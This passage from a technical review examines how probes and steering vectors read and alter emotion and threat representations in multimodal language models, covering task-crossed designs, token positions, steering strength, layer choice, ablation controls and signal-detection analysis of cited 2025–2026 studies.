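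| Tested on | Task-invariant concept | Task-dependent concept | Answer signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, name the emotion | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Images, name the emotion | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Texts, describe the content | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Images, describe the content | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Texts, count the animals | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Images, count the animals | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

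The first two rows are the same in all three columns, so a study that uses only one instruction can't tell these cases apart.

Real results will be less clear-cut, because a probe uses whatever separates the classes, which may be a mix of percept and answer. Suppose the percept separates joy from fear by 2 under every instruction, and naming the emotion adds an answer component that separates them by 4 along a perpendicular direction. A probe trained on the naming task puts most of its weight on the answer, and its AUC on texts falls to 0.74 on the counting task. That is close to the 0.76 for a concept whose direction has turned, even though the percept here hasn't changed.

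A probe trained on the counting task has no emotion word to detect, so it has to use what the model perceives, and it scores 0.92 on the naming task. This rules out a change in the direction between tasks, which would have made transfer equally poor both ways. For a monitor that has to work under any request, it is therefore better to start training with an unrelated instruction than with a question about danger.

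Each scene occurs under all three instructions, so a grouped split has to keep all versions of a scene together. Changing the instruction may also shift the average activation, much as changing the modality does, so the comparison should use AUC or centre the activations separately in each cell.

### Which tokens to compare

The researcher should compute the six scores both at the last token of the prompt, where an answer signal should be strongest, and at the tokens of the text or image itself, where a percept should already be readable.

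The test on image tokens is informative only if the instruction comes before the image. Otherwise, in most current models, the three image cells contain identical activations at those positions, so their scores must be equal.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how much an earlier question changes the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the image activations with those for the image alone. With a system prompt before the image and the question after it, the average cosine similarity was 0.91. With both before the image, it was 0.86, and as low as 0.62 for the most affected patches. They call the second change marked, but the fixed system prompt alone had produced nearly two thirds of the average's drop from 1 to 0.86.

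Putting the question first also made the answers worse. On NaturalBench, a set of grouped questions about images, the share of groups with every answer correct fell from 35.1% to 27.0%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 27.7% to 10.2%, while Gemma-3-27B showed no real difference. To find out why, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the attention from the answer position to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last but had no measurable effect when the question came first.

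Moving the instruction to the front therefore lets it affect the image tokens but weakens its effect on the last token. A weak emotion signal at the last token might then reflect the order of the prompt rather than the task. Stating the instruction both before and after the image avoids this problem. In their tests, repeating the question recovered most of the lost accuracy.

A third position to check is the tokens of an instruction placed after the image. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that in Qwen3-VL-4B, emotional information from the image gathers at these tokens in the middle layers, before deeper layers use it to write a description. They computed emotion directions at the last input token from pairs of an expressive picture and an edited, neutral version of it. But they kept only pairs for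 which the model's response expressed the right emotion. The emotion the model perceived therefore always matched the one it expressed, so the directions could represent either.

### Inputs that the model gets wrong

When a model makes an error, its answer differs from the correct label, which helps show whether a probe reads the answer or a percept. Suppose a model names the wrong one of two emotions for 40 of 200 photographs. A probe that reads the answer will be wrong on nearly all 40. A probe that reads a percept may also do worse than usual on them, since they are probably difficult photographs, but its accuracy should not fall far below 50%.

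Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used this idea on written requests in three chat models. They computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted, and scored other requests by

s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

They then applied the score to harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, these cases were on average closer to requests of the same harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they were closer to requests that got the same response.

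The two positions differ in degree, though. When Zhao and colleagues removed the closing markers, so the model had to respond right after the request, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B. The activations at the end of the request must therefore already contain much of what produces a refusal.

They also added a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which reverses the meaning of a negative reply, because "No" now indicates that the request is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests pushed the models towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". A crossed study of danger could include a similar reversal to check whether its probe detects the danger or the word used to report it.

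### How a question changes image tokens

The question in a prompt adds some information to the image tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested whether a probe can detect from an object's image tokens that the question is about that object. They drew pictures of three objects, each with a different colour and shape, and placed one of three kinds of question before each picture.

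- Counting: "How many shapes are red in the image?" Red objects are referents (the objects asked about), and the others are not.
- Yes or no: "Is there a circle shape in the image?" The circle is the referent, if there is one.
- Spatial: "What shapes are above the green square?" The referent is the shape above the square. The green square is only a landmark, so the probe has to distinguish the other two shapes.

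Each layer and each kind of question had its own linear probe, trained on a balanced set from 1,000 pictures. The probe received the activations of all the image tokens covering one object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. The experiment was also run on InternVL3-8B.

One control prompt removed the question, a second replaced it with a caption listing all the objects, and a third replaced it with a caption listing three objects that weren't in the picture. New probes trained on activations from these prompts, with the same labels, performed at chance at every layer.

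None of the controls put the question after the picture. However, later text can't affect image tokens in these models, so putting the question last should give the same result as leaving it out. A probe on an object's image tokens should therefore detect whether the object is the referent only if the question comes first.

The controls scored at chance almost entirely because of how the study defines its labels. A red heart is a referent when the question is about red shapes but not when it is about blue ones, so the picture alone doesn't determine the right label. The controls do rule out a leak, such as referents usually appearing on the left, but they couldn't have shown that the model discards a visible property when nobody asks about it.

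Because the captions mention either every object present or none of them, they also do not rule out that the probe in the counting and yes/no tasks detects any object the text singles out, even if the text asks nothing. The spatial task is stronger evidence, because the question never names the referent's colour or shape.

A snarling dog is dangerous whether the user asks about the dog or the fence, so these results don't imply that a threat probe would fall to chance under an unrelated question. They do reveal a possible confound. If the training prompt is "Which object is dangerous?", the dangerous object is also the one the question refers to, and a probe on its image tokens could learn to detect that instead of danger. The probe would then respond to the fence when a user asks about the fence. The remedy is to ask about harmless objects in some of the training pictures.

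A second experiment by Song and colleagues is more relevant to sentiment and threat because it concerns properties that the picture has regardless of the question. They computed a direction for each colour and shape from pictures without any text. They then gave the model the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image", or the same instruction with "color", and measured how far an object's activations lay along the directions for its own colour and shape. Each instruction mainly raised the projection for the property it named. In the spatial task, the projections for the referent's colour and shape also rose, but only in late layers, several layers after the probe could first identify the referent.

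If danger behaves like shape, a question about danger would raise the scores of dangerous images. A threshold chosen under that question would then miss threats when the user asks for a caption. But danger is much more complex than shape or colour, so it may behave differently. A larger average projection also doesn't guarantee better detection, since the noise may grow too.

### Task vectors represent the instruction

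A model can also represent the task itself in a form that text and images share. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models five written examples of a task, such as "Persimmon : orange" for naming the colour of a food. They saved the activation at the separator before the answer, which they called the task vector. They then copied this vector into the same position after a picture of another food, with no other indication of the task.

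In the model Idefics2, this produced the correct answer 51% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Accuracy was 1% without any information about the task, 14% from guessing one of the answers in the examples, and only 18% with the written examples placed in the prompt in the ordinary way. The models evidently form a task vector from text that also works for pictures, even if they struggle to apply it unaided.

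When the task is to name the colour, the task vector is the same for a tomato and a lemon. A concept direction for redness would separate the two foods and should be the same whether the task is to name the colour or the taste. In the crossed design, the task vector distinguishes the three instructions, while an emotion direction distinguishes joyful from frightening inputs within each cell. Cross-modal task vectors are therefore not evidence that images and text share a representation of sentiment or threat. Luo and colleagues found that the activations for the images and the texts remained separate at the layer where the task vectors grouped by task.

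### Studies that vary the prompt

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have crossed modality with task while probing for affect or danger. The emotion comparisons by Wang et al. and Xing et al. vary the modality or source of the stimuli, but not the instruction.

The closest study for sentiment covers only text. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for sentiment in film reviews and toxicity in online comments. It used 26 versions of each input: the bare text, five prompts for each of four tasks, and five strings of random words. Relevant prompts had no consistent advantage. Probes on BERT generally improved with any prompt, even a random one, while probes on GPT-2 got worse.

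On a related measure, how well clusters of activations match the labels, BERT scored 88.4 for film reviews alone, 88.6 with sentiment prompts and 88.5 with random words. Maheswaran and Desarkar found a far larger rise in Llama 3.1 8B, from 57% to 81%, when they put a question about emotion before a tweet. The token position may explain much of the contrast, since Maheswaran and Desarkar read the last token, while Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy mostly averaged over tokens. But the older models are also much smaller and were not trained to follow instructions.

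Both studies leave open whether sentiment lies along the same direction under different prompts, because they train a separate probe for each prompt, which shows only whether sentiment is readable under that prompt. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* also leaves this open, though its probes on fine-tuned models did better with the full chat template than with the bare utterance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares four wordings of a sentiment prompt, but only by the accuracy of the model's answers.

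*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives multimodal models 13 different instructions and compares how well the activations under each predict people's brain activity. Activations under instructions for related tasks predicted much of the same brain activity. Those under visually demanding instructions, such as recognising actions, predicted more visual cortex activity that activations under other instructions did not, especially when compared with non-visual instructions. The representation therefore seems to change partly with the instruction, but the measure covers everything in the activations that relates to brain activity, and emotion could be a small part of that.

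Other papers use "task" to mean a dataset. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different question sets to detect whether an answer is true have nearly perpendicular directions. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the cosine between such directions never exceeded 0.31 for three question sets in five models. These comparisons change the inputs along with the task, so they can't isolate the effect of an instruction. Despite the low cosines, a direction from science questions improved Gemma's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by 12.9 points, so a crossed study should report transfer scores as well as the angles between directions.

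## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read information that the rest of the model doesn't use. In the excavator study, a probe distinguished near workers from far ones better than the model's own answers did, so the activations contained information about distance that the answers didn't reflect. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its output changes.

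### Idle information

Suppose danger in the input raises two numbers in an activation by 1 each, with equal noise in both, and the later layers use only the first. A probe on either number detects danger equally well, but changing the second has no effect on the model's answer. The probes can't reveal this difference because they are trained on the researcher's labels, not on the model's behaviour.

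Unused information is unsurprising in a residual stream. Layers only add to the stream, so a detail from an early layer can remain long after the last layer that uses it. A probe can also combine many weak traces of a concept in a way that no later layer does. Whether information is used also depends on the task. A model might use the distance between a worker and an excavator to describe the scene but not to judge the hazard.

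Still, a gap between a probe's results and the model's answers doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The excavator probe learned from pictures labelled near and far, whereas the model had to decide for itself what counts as a hazard. The model may have used the distance but given it too little weight.

### How to add or remove a direction

Steering adds a concept direction to the activations while the model runs:

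h′ = h + c v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A negative c pushes the other way.

The emotion and fear studies used vectors of very different lengths. Xing and colleagues added a vector half as long as the average activation, at one layer and only at the image tokens. Wang and colleagues added a vector 12% as long as the activation at each of four layers, and Zhou added one about 7% as long at each of three. Zhou avoided larger vectors because one as long as the activation would have been about seven times the difference between frightening and neutral scenes. Adding a vector that large can move the activations far outside their normal range, and the model's output may then be weak evidence of how it normally works.

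Removal, or ablation, deletes whatever an activation contains along v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

To remove several directions at once, researchers make them perpendicular, put them in the columns of a matrix B, and compute h′ = h − B Bᵀ h. Every input then scores 0 along each direction. But 0 isn't always neutral. If harmless photographs average 9 along v and dangerous ones 11, a score of 0 is far from both, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting the score to 10 would remove the difference with less disruption.

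Both methods need at least two controls. The first is to repeat the operation with a random direction, which shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the output. This control is weak, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with anything the later layers read. A direction for a different real concept, such as happiness in a study of fear, is a harder test. The second control is to measure an unrelated output, which should stay the same. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy, its accuracy on school maths problems hardly changed (16% before, 18% after). But its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 49%, from 5.62 to 8.39, which they call moderate.

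### Text-derived vectors at image tokens

If text and images share a usable representation of emotion, a vector computed from stories should change how a model interprets a face. Xing and colleagues tested this by adding such vectors at every image token while the model processed faces it had classified correctly. They used stories written by Qwen3-VL and did not correct for the difference between modalities. The table shows the average change in log-probability for the injected emotion and for the five competing emotions on AffectNet faces.

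| Model | Text vector: injected emotion | Text vector: competitors | Image vector: injected emotion | Image vector: competitors | Random direction: injected emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.77 | −1.09 | +4.96 | −1.43 | +0.19 |
| InternVL3.5 | +1.88 | −0.36 | +2.19 | −0.52 | +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.20 | −0.23 | +1.29 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

A rise of 4.77 in log probability multiplies the probability by about 118. The text vectors worked nearly as well as the image vectors in all three models, and slightly better on RAF-DB faces. Subtracting the vectors reversed the pattern.

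The two kinds of vector work equally well, although their average cosine in Qwen3-VL is only 0.25. This may be because both partly align with a third direction, to which the model does respond. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction and their remaining parts are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they have equal effects on the model. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that the model responds only to the image direction. In that case, the text vector would act like an image vector a quarter as long, or 12.5% of the average activation, but an image vector at 10% raised the injected emotion by only 1.66, far less than 4.77.

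Another experiment supports this. Xing and colleagues aligned the vectors from all three models, averaged them over models and sources, and split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into a part inside the space spanned by these averages and a part outside it. The inside part steered the model slightly more strongly than the whole vector, while the outside part had almost no effect.

They also tested whether emotion steering affects only emotion predictions. In Qwen3-VL, injecting an emotion changed the emotion prediction for 47% of RAF-DB faces, averaged over the six emotions, but the gender prediction for only 2%. The model therefore hadn't simply lost the ability to interpret faces. The comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because the model's gender predictions may be much more confident than its emotion predictions, and confident predictions are harder to change.

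The 47% also combines very different rates for individual emotions, from 13% of predictions for disgust to 79% for anger. In a larger test on 3,500 AffectNet images, injecting disgust made the model answer "disgust" for only 32 of them. A large average rise in log-probability can leave the answer unchanged if the emotion was already very unlikely.

Injecting an emotion vector also changed answers about the feelings of the assistant, or of somebody who wasn't in the picture, and the effect was about 70% as large as for the person in the picture. Injecting the vector just before the answer worked nearly as well as injecting it at the image tokens. Part of the effect may therefore come from making an emotion word more likely whatever the question, rather than from changing what the model perceives in the face.

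However, steering also changed answers to a question about safety, so it can't only be promoting emotion words. Xing and colleagues asked the model whether the image was safe or dangerous, and measured the change in log p(safe) − log p(dangerous).

| Injected emotion | Change on RAF-DB | Change on AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Disgust | +0.18 | −0.31 |
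| Sadness | +0.52 | −0.30 |
| Surprise | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| Happiness | +0.77 | +0.59 |

Fear multiplied the odds of "dangerous" by about 7 on RAF-DB and 3 on AffectNet. Happiness at the same strength shifted the answer towards "safe", so the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect. But these are average shifts over pictures of faces, so they don't show whether the model got better at telling dangerous pictures from safe ones.

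### Better detection or more alarms

Zhou made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for neutral scenes from the average for frightening ones. Zhou then added half of this vector at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while the model assessed buildings after earthquakes. The model first wrote a report on the photographs, then chose a green, yellow or red label using that report, similar past cases and inspection rules. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe and should have received a red label.

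| Condition | Unsafe buildings labelled red, of 37 | Other buildings labelled red, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 |

The fear vector made the model more likely to report hazards, as lowering its threshold would, but not better at detecting them. The model found 18 more unsafe buildings but also raised 10 false alarms, where before it had raised none. If it had become better at detecting hazards, it would have found more unsafe buildings without raising more false alarms.

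Signal detection theory separates the two effects. The separation d′, introduced earlier for monitors, measures detection. The criterion c measures how much evidence the model needs before it reports a hazard:

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where H and F are again the detection and false-alarm rates, here for red labels. Steering lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, a large move towards reporting hazards. Meanwhile d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The fall is less certain than it looks, because Φ⁻¹(0) is infinite and Zhou had to adjust the rates to handle the absence of false alarms. A single false alarm before steering would have put the starting d′ at about 1.03 as well. The safe conclusion is that detection didn't improve.

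Zhou argues that steering is still better than lowering the threshold on the model's output probabilities. Lowering it until the model labelled 38 buildings red, the same number as with steering, gave a d′ of only 0.53. But the model found 25 unsafe buildings with the lower threshold and 28 with steering, and a difference of three buildings is weak evidence that steering is better.

Steering the model only while it wrote its report produced 94% of the increase in correctly labelled unsafe buildings, whereas steering only its final choice added one correct label. Adding fear made the reports describe worse damage on average, but so did subtracting it, and the model with fear subtracted labelled no building red. The vector changed the reports in some way that their severity ratings don't capture.

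The evidence that the effect is specific to fear is also incomplete. A happiness vector added only one correct red label, so not every emotion vector produces the effect. But Zhou found no strength at which a sadness vector left the model usable, so general unpleasantness could still explain the result. Zhou also tested only one random direction at the strength used for the building results.

If a vector makes the model say "dangerous" more often, that isn't necessarily evidence that the model uses that vector to recognise danger. To test this for a threat monitor, the experiment needs both dangerous and harmless inputs, and it should report d′ (how well the model tells the two apart) as well as the change in answers.

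### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best. Wang and colleagues tested this practice in three omni-modal models. They trained emotion probes at every layer, then injected emotion vectors at one layer at a time while the models responded to neutral prompts. A separate classifier estimated the emotion of each response. The vectors came from text, images and audio combined, so the experiment didn't test transfer between modalities.

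The table lists each layer with its relative depth, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. The correlation is between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers. The final column shows how much injecting a joy vector at four layers together raised the probability of joy.

| Model | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer | Correlation | Rise in joy, four layers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
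| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 | +0.55 (+0.39 to +0.69) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 | +0.42 (+0.29 to +0.54) |
| MiniCPM-o | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 | +0.02 (−0.06 to +0.12) |

The best layers to read and to steer were 7 to 10 layers apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing the layer by probe accuracy is a mistake, and that injecting in the right place is about 26 times as effective. The 26-fold figure comes from this comparison in Qwen2.5-Omni, based on 30 prompts:

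| Layers injected | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 only, the best layer to read | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

An effect of 0.549 is 26 times as large as one of 0.021, but the two conditions differ in both the number and position of the layers. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by about 7, and going from one layer to four multiplies it by another 3.6. A fairer test would also inject at four late layers.

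Even the factor of 7 is unreliable, because its denominator is close to zero. If we first subtract the results for random directions, the 26-fold ratio becomes more than 300-fold. It is better to compare the layers by subtraction. The effect at layer 18 was 0.13 larger than at layer 27, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. A larger sweep of single layers, with 20 prompts and five random seeds, is stronger evidence that position matters. Joy rose by 0.194 at layer 18 and hardly at all in the first and last few layers.

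The last layer is a bad place to steer because no later layer can process a vector added to its output, so the vector can only change the scores for the next word directly. When Wang and colleagues projected each layer's activations onto the vocabulary, the target emotion's word typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best at layers where the model already represents the emotion but hasn't yet selected a word.

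Probe accuracy can still help in choosing a layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes had reached 95% of their peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer to steer. All three correlations are also positive. Zhou chose layers 22 to 24 of 28 by probe accuracy alone and changed most of the building labels.

The claim that steering works in the same part of every network needs more evidence. The three best steering layers lie between relative depths of 0.48 and 0.74, but three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The evidence is weakest for MiniCPM-o, where injecting at four layers had no measurable effect and the peak of the single-layer curve may be mostly noise.

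Xing and colleagues found good layers outside that band. In Qwen3-VL, the gap between the injected emotion and its competitors was largest at a relative depth of 0.25, and in Ministral-3 at 0.41. They steered image tokens and measured the next word, whereas Wang and colleagues rated whole responses, so the best depth may depend on what researchers steer and how they measure the effect. In both studies, steering was weak in layers near the output.

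Most of the evidence from Wang and colleagues also concerns joy. When GPT-5.5, rather than the classifier, rated responses to 150 prompts, steering raised joy by 0.246 but sadness and anger by only about 0.02 each. A layer that works well for steering joy may not work well for steering fear or threat.

### What happens after removal

Removing a property from a model's activations tests whether the model depends on it more directly than steering does. In 2021, Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg introduced a removal method called amnesic probing and applied it to the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this until new linear probes could no longer find the property. They then measured how much worse BERT predicted missing words, and compared this with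 the effect of removing random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much BERT's performance fell when that property was removed.

Xing and colleagues removed emotion directions from the image tokens of Qwen3-VL at layer 24 of 36. The six emotion vectors span five dimensions after centring, and removing all five cut accuracy from 98.6% to 78.1% on AffectNet and from 99.3% to 81.4% on RAF-DB. Removing a random five-dimensional space left accuracy at about 99%. The model therefore uses something in those emotion dimensions, but it kept most of its ability to recognise emotion, since guessing among seven labels would be right only 14% of the time.

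The random space is again a weak control. On average, five random dimensions out of 4,096 contain 0.12% of an activation's squared length, and the emotion dimensions probably contain more. Removing five dimensions with as much variation as the emotion dimensions would be a stronger control.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, removed individual units instead of directions. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of units in the language model's feed-forward layers that were most distinctively active for it. They did this separately for recordings of speech and photographs of faces, then set the selected units to zero. The table shows the effect on the modality the units were selected from. The final column, calculated from the two before it, is the average change over all five emotions.

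| Model and input | Accuracy before | Matched emotion | Other emotions | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, faces | 60.5% | −25.8 | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| MiniCPM-o, faces | 64.0% | −10.3 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, faces | 48.6% | −10.4 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, speech | 35.9% | −14.9 | +1.4 | −1.9 |
| MiniCPM-o, speech | 27.5% | −5.3 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | 36.9% | −11.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 |

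Random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about one point at most. MiniCPM-o evidently has components that matter for recognising emotion in faces, even though steering it towards joy failed. Its speech results are hard to interpret because its accuracy started only 7.5 points above chance.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the units found from speech on faces, and vice versa. They report that in both directions, switching off these units hurt performance on the matching emotion more than on the others. This is more direct evidence of shared processing than a probe score, because the same units affect both tasks. The speech and face sets overlapped only slightly, though more for matching emotions.

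However, the measure has the same weakness as the number of red labels in the building study. Accuracy on angry faces can fall because the model can no longer recognise anger or because it has become less likely to answer "anger" whatever the face shows. In the second case, accuracy on other emotions should rise a little, as it did. Amplifying the units by 50% produced results that also fit the second explanation. In Gemma, it raised accuracy on the matched emotion by 16.5 points for faces but lowered accuracy on the other four by a mean of 4.6 points. The average over all five emotions changed by less than one point in all six cases.

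The shared units could also help the model choose its answer after it has perceived the emotion. In both tasks the model had to choose an emotion from a list, so units that help it select "anger" would matter for both voices and faces. Zhao and colleagues randomised the order of the options and asked for a letter, so the units can't just produce a particular word or letter, but they could still represent the chosen emotion instead of the perceived one. A useful further test would be to ask a question that depends on the emotion without naming it, such as whether the speaker is about to start a fight.

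### Why removal can mislead

Removing a probe's direction from the activations may damage other features. In 2022, Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma showed that, even under favourable conditions, a probe can rely on features that only correlate with the concept. Removing its direction can then destroy those features while leaving part of the concept in place.

In the earlier example of sentiment and review length, sentiment changed only the first of two numbers, but logistic regression used the direction (1, −0.9) because the second number helped to cancel noise. Removing that direction deletes some of the information about length and leaves some sentiment, which a new probe could read with an AUC of 0.63. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), would remove all the sentiment, but it would still delete the first number's information about length. If the model then did worse, the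 cause could be the loss of sentiment or the loss of information about length.

Deleting a component may also have little effect because another component carries the same information, even if the model normally uses both. Researchers may also remove information too late. In a smaller version of Qwen3-VL, emotional information from the image gathers at the instruction's tokens in the middle layers. By layer 24, where Xing and colleagues removed their directions, much of the information in the image tokens may already have reached other tokens. That could explain why recognition fell by only about 20 points. Removing the directions at every layer and token would be a stricter test, but it would also cause more unintended damage.

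Finally, a direction that steers a model isn't necessarily the one it normally uses. Zhou also identified 256 units associated with fear. Switching them off reduced the share of frightening scenes that the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected the other emotions. Yet amplifying or switching off the same units in the building task changed only one correct red label, while the fear vector changed 18. Recognising fear in photographs depends on those units, but the vector apparently influences building labels in some other way. To show that a model relies on a threat direction, researchers would have to remove it during the task and find that d′ falls more than when they remove comparable directions.
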